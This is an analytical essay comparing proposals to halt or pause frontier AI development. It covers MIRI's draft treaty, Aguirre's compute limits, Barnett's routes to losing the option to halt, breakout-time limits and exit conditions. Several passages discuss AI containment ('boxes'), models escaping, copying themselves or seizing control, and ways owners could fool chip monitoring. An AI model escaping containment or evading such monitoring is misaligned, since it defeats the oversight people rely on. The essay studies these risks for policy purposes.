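Helm-Burger would let a government project keep building stronger AI inside a box. The governance team at MIRI, whose president is Nate Soares, wants to halt that development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (November 2025) give the full text of a fifteen-article agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, as an example of what states could sign. They concede that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

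The United States and China would lead the agreement and press every other country to join. The two would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would track chips, monitor training and propose updates to the rules. The agreement would have no end date. MIRI wants it to last until developers can build superintelligence safely, and thinks that could take decades.

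MIRI defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so the draft agreement would treat any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

### What the training limits would stop

The draft measures the computation used to train a model by counting FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations.

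| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Developers need no permission. |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developers submit their code and data in advance. Inspectors from both the US and China must approve the run, and the technical body can pause it. |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Members forbid it. |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Members forbid it. |

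The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the agreement's limit. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released that August, took about 5 × 10²⁴. Neither was the strongest model of its day. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model to pass 10²⁵, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement cites an estimate that about 30 models had done so by 2025. The agreement would therefore forbid anyone to train another model on the scale of GPT-4 or a successor to the models of 2026.

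MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the team set the limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, which costs only about a million dollars to reach. Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a superintelligence, and the team compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff. It also expected a delay of a year or two before any agreement took effect, during which better methods would achieve more with the same computation. The team admits that it is still gambling that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough to train a superintelligence.

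People could keep using the models they already have. The technical body could also exempt specialised work, such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety evaluations, even when it exceeds the limit.

### Finding and monitoring the chips

Large training runs need specialised chips, which are expensive and come from very few factories. Within 120 days, each member would have to gather every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared sites that inspectors can visit. The H100 is a common AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners of smaller clusters that were moved would keep their chips and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are.

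Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because that many can't do much computation quickly. Under favourable assumptions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, two years to reach 10²⁴, and at least 20 years to match the compute used to train GPT-4.

A somewhat larger cluster is a more serious problem. The authors think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s from its size and power use. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect that finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But 100 hidden H100s could reach the forbidden level in about four months. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) named small data centres as one of the plan's weak points and worried that the US and China might each set some chips aside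 for a secret project.

New chips are easier to track. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce those processors. Scher estimates that nearly all these processors come from about three factories, so inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to its declared site.

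Inspectors would then have to distinguish running an old model, which the agreement allows, from training a new one. They could rerun a sample of the owner's declared work to check that it gives the same results. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, which would hamper training far more than running a finished model, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange large updates. If inspectors couldn't tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher describes research on these methods as early-stage, and the draft's commentary estimates that monitoring features secure enough to build into the chips themselves would take two to five years to develop.

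### Better algorithms and the ban on research

Scher and colleagues share Helm-Burger's worry that a halt to large training runs would push researchers towards better algorithms. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After *t* years at that rate, a run of *C* FLOP would achieve what takes *C* × 3ᵗ FLOP today.

If the computation needed for a given result falls threefold each year, it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years. The unmonitored limit is a hundredth of the forbidden one, so by then 16 unmonitored chips could do in a week what now takes 10²⁴ FLOP. Progress also comes in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven. MIRI adds that the recent trend appears to be much faster than threefold a year.

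The technical body could respond by lowering the limits, but it would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually home computers. To avoid this, the draft restricts research on:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to spread training across many sites, or to evade the limits
- more powerful or efficient AI chips, and better ways to make them

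The technical body would forbid some of this work and monitor the rest. Members would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work. Any run above 10²² FLOP could use only methods on an approved list.

Research on a particular application, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. This boundary is hard to draw. A hospital team trying to read scans more accurately might find a way to train any neural network with a tenth of the computation, which is the kind of discovery the agreement is meant to prevent. Under the draft, each country would set up a secure way to report such accidents. The draft doesn't offer a precise test for recognising restricted research in advance, and leaves the boundary to a committee with a representative from each member. One possible test is whether a method would also work well in an unrelated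 field. That would cover the hospital's discovery, but also a great deal of ordinary statistics.

The legal basis is also uncertain. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, some nuclear information counts as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. A magazine challenged this rule in 1979 when it planned to print an account of how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violates free speech.

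Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. The US and China could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. These measures might expose a large secret laboratory, but three people with a new idea and ordinary computers could easily escape notice. In his talk, Scher called verification of the ban "one of our big question marks".

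The ban would slow progress even if some people broke it, because most researchers want legal, paid work and build on what others publish. The ban becomes much weaker once AI systems can do the research, because inspectors would then have to monitor the work of every capable model as well as that of a few thousand people.

### Enforcement inside and outside the agreement

The draft promises protection and asylum to whistleblowers who report violations. A member that suspects a secret site can ask for an inspection, and the host country then has 24 hours to let inspectors in. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so either the US or China could block one on its own territory. This makes the rules weakest between the two countries that have the most AI and trust each other least. To compensate, the draft has each country run its own intelligence operations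 and forbids either to interfere with the other's satellites and similar monitoring.

A single reckless project in a country that hasn't joined could defeat the agreement. In a later post, MIRI argues that members could prevent this mainly by refusing to sell chips and chip-making machines to outsiders, whose existing chips would gradually wear out. Countries that joined would get access to members' computers for permitted uses, and members might ban imports of AI services from countries that refused. MIRI concedes that an outside country could in theory make up for its lack of chips with better algorithms, but expects this to take many years.

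If a country still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, the draft allows them to sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. A member that did this would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat was gone. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet attack and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents.

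Members would promise not to retaliate against such an attack, but a country outside the agreement would not have promised this. An air strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the agreement is supposed to help prevent. MIRI answers that states will act against threats to their survival whatever a treaty says, and that clear rules make it less likely that anyone will provoke them. This is plausible if a small country breaks the rules, but much less so if China or the United States does.

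A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters. MIRI acknowledges that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

### Why the authors do not rely on containment

The draft limits computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. A limit on ability would take effect only once a model had reached it, and MIRI warns that by then a dangerous AI "may be impossible to contain". Scher and colleagues also doubt that people could get useful alignment research out of an AI they don't trust. They think this approach might work with much more caution than AI companies show today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

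On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares add that companies won't box their systems anyway, because an AI that can use email, browse the web and run arbitrary code is more profitable. This is a strong argument against relying on voluntary boxing, but a careful company could use a stricter box if a treaty restrained its rivals.

The agreement's main advantage over a box is that it also binds careless rivals. It would also limit the damage from some leaks. A spy who stole a better training method would still need chips to use it, and if the run were monitored, inspectors would notice that the method wasn't on the approved list. A stolen model would be harder to control, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it, and small clusters would remain unmonitored.

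The agreement's largest gap is existing AI systems. The models that broke into Hugging Face would still be legal to run, and their owners could give them up to 10²³ FLOP of further training. Once a developer has released a model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft in August 2025, they thought existing models weren't obviously able to do much to advance research towards superintelligence, but models have improved a great deal since. They accept that if a model could do such research, governments would have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which would be more intrusive.

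Companies would therefore still need boxes under the agreement, but they would have a better chance of building good ones. If the strongest systems stopped improving, or improved only slowly, engineers could find and fix a box's weaknesses without facing a more capable model every few months.

### The costs of a halt and how it might end

The draft's articles on duration and revision contain no test for when to end the halt, and some critics say that it has no exit plan. MIRI does suggest conditions outside those articles, such as several years in which researchers successfully solve alignment problems, and strong controls against misuse. But the articles leave the decision to the Executive Council, where either the US or China could keep the restrictions in place indefinitely. MIRI can fairly reply that people who have studied the problem for ten more years will be better able to write the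 test.

A related criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a halt could slow the alignment research it is meant to allow time for. Researchers learn about alignment partly by studying capable models and using them as assistants. The exemption for safety evaluations would help a little. A halt at today's level would still give up valuable help if a box can hold a system strong enough to contribute to alignment research, but without such a box that help wouldn't be safe to use.

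The agreement would also have large economic costs, which the draft acknowledges. The world would miss out on advances in medicine or science that stronger general-purpose AI might have brought, the US would give up its lead, and inspections could expose commercial and military secrets. Scher compares the agreement with the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The market for those chemicals was worth about $10 billion, while Nvidia's shares alone were worth $4 trillion in 2025. Sales and share values aren't directly comparable, but AI companies clearly have far more to lose than the chemical makers did, and more money to spend on resisting.

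Whether the benefits of a halt justify these drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is. A Lawfare review calls the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book unproven, because nobody has settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system. But Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt, since nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 could reasonably disagree, particularly if the halt might last for decades.

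Governments could also abuse the powers the agreement gives them, which include gathering computers in a few places and tracking individual scientists. MIRI replies that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. It suggests safeguards such as narrow legal powers and oversight by several countries. But its comparison with the present course assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive fairly soon. If it is a long way off, the agreement would create a system of surveillance without preventing anything worse in the meantime.

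### Aguirre's higher limit

Anthony Aguirre also wants governments to limit computation, but he would allow much stronger AI. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the worst risks come from systems that are highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once. Aguirre would keep "tool AI" that lacks at least one of these properties, such as a brilliant program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, or a general assistant that can't act without a person.

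| | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
| Monitoring or registration above | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Checks on chip clusters above | 16 H100s | About 1,000 H100s |
| Speed limit on running an AI | None | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

Aguirre's training limit is 1,000 times higher, so it would allow a new GPT-4 and models well beyond it. He aims mainly to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and accepts that some powerful and dangerous systems might appear below the limit. For those, he relies on regulation and liability law. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody had been careless, and executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Developers of tools would face only ordinary liability, which gives companies a financial reason to prefer building tools.

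The speed limit partly fills a gap in MIRI's draft, because it applies to models after training. An AI would need roughly 100,000 H100s at full power to reach it, so the limit wouldn't have restrained a few hundred agents like those at OpenAI. It is meant for a far larger system that could think and act too fast for people to respond.

Aguirre would build much of the enforcement into the chips. A chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new permission, which could require signatures from several governments. The chip could also prove roughly where it is. If a station sends it a signal and gets a signed reply within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the station, because nothing travels faster than light. Aguirre thinks existing chips already have the hardware for a first version. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic, and expect secure monitoring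 features to take two to five years.

He acknowledges that better algorithms would weaken a limit on computation, which is the problem that led MIRI to restrict research. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for the same performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would match one of 10²⁷ in about seven and a half years. His international agency could lower the limit in response, but he accepts that computation might eventually become largely irrelevant, and that governments would then have to regulate abilities or risks directly. His plan is easier to enforce at first than MIRI's, because inspectors can ignore small clusters and most researchers can carry on as before, but it will need revision sooner if algorithms keep improving.

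Aguirre would allow stronger systems than MIRI would, but he doesn't want developers to build a dangerous one and study it afterwards. Once it existed, its owner would be under great pressure to use it, and others would be tempted to steal it. This objection applies directly to Helm-Burger's project, and a good box would answer only part of it, because the owner could still open the box.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier proposals and goes less far than either plan. It recommends a treaty that would require strict oversight above a set amount of computation, including audits of each model and of its developer's security. Developers who accepted the oversight could continue above that threshold, so the auditors would need to know how capable a system each developer's box could hold.

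## Whether a pause can wait until containment is about to fail

MIRI wants to halt the development of stronger AI now, while Aguirre would let it go much further first. Someone who trusts today's boxes might prefer to delay a pause until they are about to fail. For this to work, governments would have to recognise that moment and still be able to stop AI development.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out 15 ways governments could lose the ability to halt AI. Peter Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to keep that option in case they later decide the risks are unacceptable, but he doesn't ask them to halt AI now.

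The halt Barnett has in mind follows MIRI's draft agreement and would leave people free to use existing models. Governments would act before anyone trained a "catastrophically dangerous" model. He defines this term broadly to include AI that could cause a catastrophe itself, AI that could substantially help build such a system, and AI that somebody could modify to do either.

Preventing a model's training is much easier than controlling the model afterwards. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run. Suppose 10,000 chips can train a model in three months, and each copy then runs on eight. A country with 160 hidden chips would need more than 15 years to train that model, but if it stole the finished model, it could run 20 copies at once.

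### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett sorts the routes into four groups and rates how reversible each one is:

| Group | What could go wrong | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Smuggling, stockpiling and secret military sites leave too many existing chips in unknown places. | Difficult |
| Chips | New chips come from too many factories to track. | Difficult |
| Chips | Owners learn to fool the monitoring, or other countries suspect that they can. | Yes |
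| Training limits | Developers learn to train one dangerous model across many small clusters. | Difficult |
| Training limits | Better algorithms cut the computation that a dangerous model needs. | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | A new kind of AI needs far less training, or models become dangerous when they reason for longer. | Almost impossible |
| Training limits | Restrictions on research fail because researchers move abroad or states hide their work. | Difficult |
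| Dangerous models | A developer trains a dangerous model, even without releasing it. | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Somebody publishes or steals the model. | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | A model that can copy itself and find its own computers gets loose. | Almost impossible |
| Politics | People and businesses come to depend on AI and want more of it. | Difficult |
| Politics | AI companies become powerful enough to block restrictions. | Yes |
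| Politics | Major powers refuse inspections. | Yes |
| Politics | Countries don't expect to face consequences if they cheat. | Yes |
| Politics | The US and China go to war, or AI development spreads to many more countries. | Difficult |

Some of these problems make others worse. Hidden chips do little harm while a dangerous model needs a huge data centre, but much more once developers can link small clusters together or train the same model with less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slow rate, a training run small enough to go unmonitored under MIRI's draft could produce a model that now needs a run at the forbidden limit in about four years. At the fast rate, this would take less than 14 months.

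The ratings are Barnett's own judgements, but they follow a plausible pattern. Three of the four reversible problems are political, while all five of the nearly irreversible ones involve new knowledge or new models. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but nobody can take back a published training method or a model that thousands of people have downloaded. If governments wait until they have the political will to stop AI, they may no longer have the technical means to do so.

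Barnett also thinks nobody can see the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many scattered chips would be too many, and until a developer has trained a model, nobody knows what it will be able to do. He therefore advises governments to act early rather than wait for clearer signs.

### What a box can preserve

Boxing helps with two of the routes, because a good box makes it harder for a dangerous model to leak or escape. It doesn't stop chips from spreading or algorithms from improving, and algorithms may even improve faster if a laboratory uses its boxed AI for AI research.

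A more serious difficulty is that a model strong enough to strain the best box is almost certainly dangerous in Barnett's sense. If governments wait until then, they will already have let someone train one. Even if the box holds, a pause is then much harder to enforce, because the owner couldn't prove to a rival country that every copy had been deleted. The best downloadable models take up only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

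Other countries would then have to monitor the developer, and perhaps every small cluster that could run a stolen copy. Barnett thinks this may be prohibitively difficult. By his reasoning, the best time to pause is before anyone has a dangerous model.

### The case for waiting

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate in which some participants favoured a "surgical pause", timed for just before AI becomes dangerous. Safety researchers learn more from advanced models, so they would make better use of a later pause. If the leading country is two years ahead, it can pause for almost two years and still finish first. A six-month pause that came too early would use up a quarter of that lead on studying models that may be too weak to teach researchers much.

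If chips keep improving during an early pause, companies may make one large jump in capability when training resumes. Researchers would then lose the chance to find problems gradually in weaker systems.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports preparing for a pause but gives a reason to use it sparingly. He thinks a large coalition of countries could probably sustain one for a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades. At one estimated rate of algorithmic progress, a rogue project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in just over two years. If governments can expect a pause to last only a few years, they have good reason to save it for when it would be most useful.

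Carlsmith also weighs the harm of delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and safe superintelligence might save many of them. He puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from other causes at 0.1%. On these figures, a further year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years would easily achieve that. But the reduction in risk depends on what researchers can learn during the delay, so a badly timed pause could do as much harm while reducing the risk less.

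Political will may also take time to develop. Forethought, a research group, suggests that the US commit in advance to a one-month pause, to begin when a panel of experts decides that AI has started to accelerate technological progress dramatically. Countries that also paused could send delegates to a convention to draft treaties. By then the danger should be clearer to politicians, and the delegates would have better AI to help them. The US would lose little of its lead in a month, and the convention could extend the pause.

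These plans depend on somebody recognising the right moment, and a case at Anthropic suggests that this is hard. The company has an early-warning threshold for how much AI speeds up its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which saw a private version of the same report, calculated from one indicator that it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, mainly because of what it expected from future models.

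If the company with the best data can't easily tell whether it has crossed its own threshold, a government is unlikely to time a pause to within a few months. It also can't count on a disaster to make the timing obvious. The July breaches were a warning of sorts, but they didn't lead to an international agreement, and MIRI points out that a catastrophe may come without any warning.

### Building the brakes first

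Carlsmith proposes building the ability to halt AI development before deciding whether to use it. MIRI calls this an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that countries would need to stop their own development and check that others had stopped too. These could take years to build, so MIRI wants to start before governments agree that a halt is necessary. People who disagree about the risk of extinction might still support the off switch, since it would also help against terrorists who use AI.

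Barnett proposes five steps:

1. Find out where AI chips are, and require new ones to report their location securely or stop working. Encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips.
2. Keep chip-making concentrated in a few places by restricting exports of the machines it requires.
3. Develop ways to tell whether chips are training a model or running one.
4. Require AI companies to report their models' abilities and any incidents, and perhaps station inspectors at the companies permanently, as the US does at nuclear plants.
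5. Begin exchanging information with rival countries, such as where the main data centres are.

None of these steps stops anyone from training a model, so most of the arguments for waiting don't apply to them. A surgical pause depends on them, because a government can't stop AI at the last moment unless it already has the means. But Carlsmith's main worry about international restraint is that it could concentrate power, and a system that can locate and disable every AI chip would be valuable to a government that wanted to abuse it.

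The same tools could make countries more willing to stop. In the earlier example of two companies, each earned more with a loose box whatever its rival did. Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be different, because the winner could die too. He imagines a 50% chance of extinction if a country builds it first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly.

Suppose the country assigns a value of 100 to a future it leads, 75 to a shared one, 50 to one its rival leads, and 0 to extinction. If its rival goes slowly, it can expect 67.5 from also going slowly (90% of 75), but only 50 from racing (50% of 100). If its rival races, it can expect only 20 from going slowly (40% of 50), so it will probably race too. Each country does best to slow down when it is confident that the other will, and monitoring could give it that confidence. But Carlsmith acknowledges that this doesn't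 work with a leader who thinks the risk of extinction is tiny.

### Setting limits by breakout time

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having a bomb. A September 2026 proposal applies the same idea, known as breakout time, to AI. Governments would set their limit according to how long a violator would need to get from permitted AI to dangerous AI, defined as AI that can improve itself without human help or carry out attacks with biological weapons.

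Unlike a stock of enriched uranium, which doesn't help anyone enrich the next batch faster, a stronger AI model can help to build its successor. The last steps towards danger may therefore be the quickest, so a limit just below the danger level gives inspectors very little time.

Suppose governments could score AI on a scale where 100 is dangerous. A secret project needs 12 months to get from 60 to 70, nine more to reach 80, six more to reach 90 and three more to reach 100. Inspectors take six months to find the project, and governments take another four to shut it down.

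| Highest score allowed | Breakout time | Breakout time if progress becomes twice as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 months | 15 months |
| 70 | 18 months | 9 months |
| 80 | 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 90 | 3 months | 1.5 months |

With a limit of 80, the project would succeed a month before anyone stopped it. A limit of 70 would leave eight months to spare. If somebody then leaked a training method that made progress twice as fast, 70 would also be too high. Governments would have to lower the limit to 60, or slow the project down by cutting the number of chips that anyone may hold.

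Suppose the best box can contain AI up to a score of 90. If governments wait until the box is about to fail, they will pause at 90, when a violator with a model at that level is only three months from danger. A pause may therefore have to begin well below the level at which boxes fail, even if every box works as intended.

Real governments have no such scale and can only guess at the number of months. The proposal allows for this by aiming for a breakout time of two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one year. But in September its author thought that, at the current pace, AI was already only one or two years from fully improving itself, and would therefore delete at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1 models. Barnett's point about deletion is a serious problem here, because anyone who secretly kept a copy would have a head start over everyone who complied.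 Limits on chips avoid that problem, although inspectors would still have to find the chips.

### When to lift the limits

A pause also needs a way to end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at earlier treaties on weapons and the environment, and found none that specified when its goal would be met and the whole treaty would end. Most only explain how a country can leave. For AI, the July 2026 paper recommends the following:

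- The limits last for five years. During that time, a new international organisation works out the conditions for relaxing them.
- The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society.
- Members have to approve the conditions. If they can't agree after five years, they may extend the limits for two more years or end the agreement.
- A member can leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

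Finke postpones setting the conditions for ending the limits because nobody can yet say exactly what would make stronger AI safe. A fixed end date would be simpler, but companies could spend the pause preparing to race when it was over. The limits could instead end after a period without AI accidents, but an opponent could stage accidents to prolong them, and a lack of accidents with weak systems would be little evidence that stronger ones were safe.

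The five-year term would reassure people who fear a permanent ban, but if the members deadlocked, the limits could lapse before anyone had found a way to make stronger AI safe. The four-month notice period is also short. Finke chose it because the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about that long, and members might need to respond to an outsider that was catching up. MIRI's draft requires 12 months. If a member were less than four months from dangerous AI when it gave notice, the others would have hardly any time to react.

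Carlsmith raises a problem with resuming development after a pause. To get permission for a stronger model, a developer would have to explain to international inspectors why it was safe, which could mean revealing how it worked. The US would expect Chinese inspectors to pass those secrets on. Domestic regulators can keep one company's secrets from another, but rival powers have no equally neutral body. Countries could therefore find it easier to agree to pause than to agree on how to resume.

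### How much time there may be

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggests AI is already speeding up its own development. The researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that the company's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attribute 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. They found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

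The estimate is rough. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Messier real-world work may not be improving as quickly. Outsiders also can't check the result properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

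Even so, the finding raises doubts about Barnett's plan, which assumes existing models are safe enough to keep running. If today's best models can already help substantially to build a more dangerous successor, governments may need to control how people use AI, as Scher and colleagues foresaw.

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The forecasters all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers than the best human team in the world. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, even the forecaster with the earliest forecast gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

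They used several methods, with central estimates for that researcher ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR's report was the biggest influence on all their forecasts. Their previous model had given less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now infer from that report. A forecast that can move by more than a year in three months is a poor basis for scheduling a last-minute pause.

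If the forecasts are about right, there isn't enough time to build the mechanisms for a pause in the ideal order. Secure monitoring features for chips might not be ready for years, so governments would have to use cruder methods first, such as switching chips off and letting rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Barnett treats this as a last resort, because it would also stop people from using existing models. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause first and governments to negotiate an agreement afterwards. They warn that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

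### Where the politics stands

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) says the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. The article objects that the ban would cover AI that people already use. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. It would target the step that most shortens breakout time.

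Support for a ban extends beyond the US. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, counts more than 150 lawmakers in the UK and Canada who want binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). Miotti concedes that there is little appetite in Washington for international cooperation.

At a summit in September, the US and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" about risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned for November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean they are negotiating over superintelligence. Neither country promised to limit its own development. Still, they could use the dialogue to exchange the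 kind of information that Barnett recommends, and the incident channel would be useful if a model escaped across a border.

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued against a pause because reckless researchers would move to countries that hadn't paused or work in illegal laboratories, and because safety research would slow if it needed government approval. Matthew Barnett, who did not write *The Closing Window*, feared that a temporary pause would become permanent, as some bans on genetic engineering have. Quintin Pope thought the greatest danger from AI was concentrated power, and opposed rules that would leave control of AI to a few large companies. Carlsmith shares some of that fear, and adds that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian countries.

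Belrose's warning about researchers moving abroad is strongest against a pause by one country, and weaker if the US and China pause together. She also argued that safety researchers need advanced models to study. That argument is weaker now than in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available, because a pause today would leave researchers with far stronger models that they don't yet understand. Pope's objection is harder to answer, because the monitoring needed to enforce a pause would also give governments more control over who can use AI.
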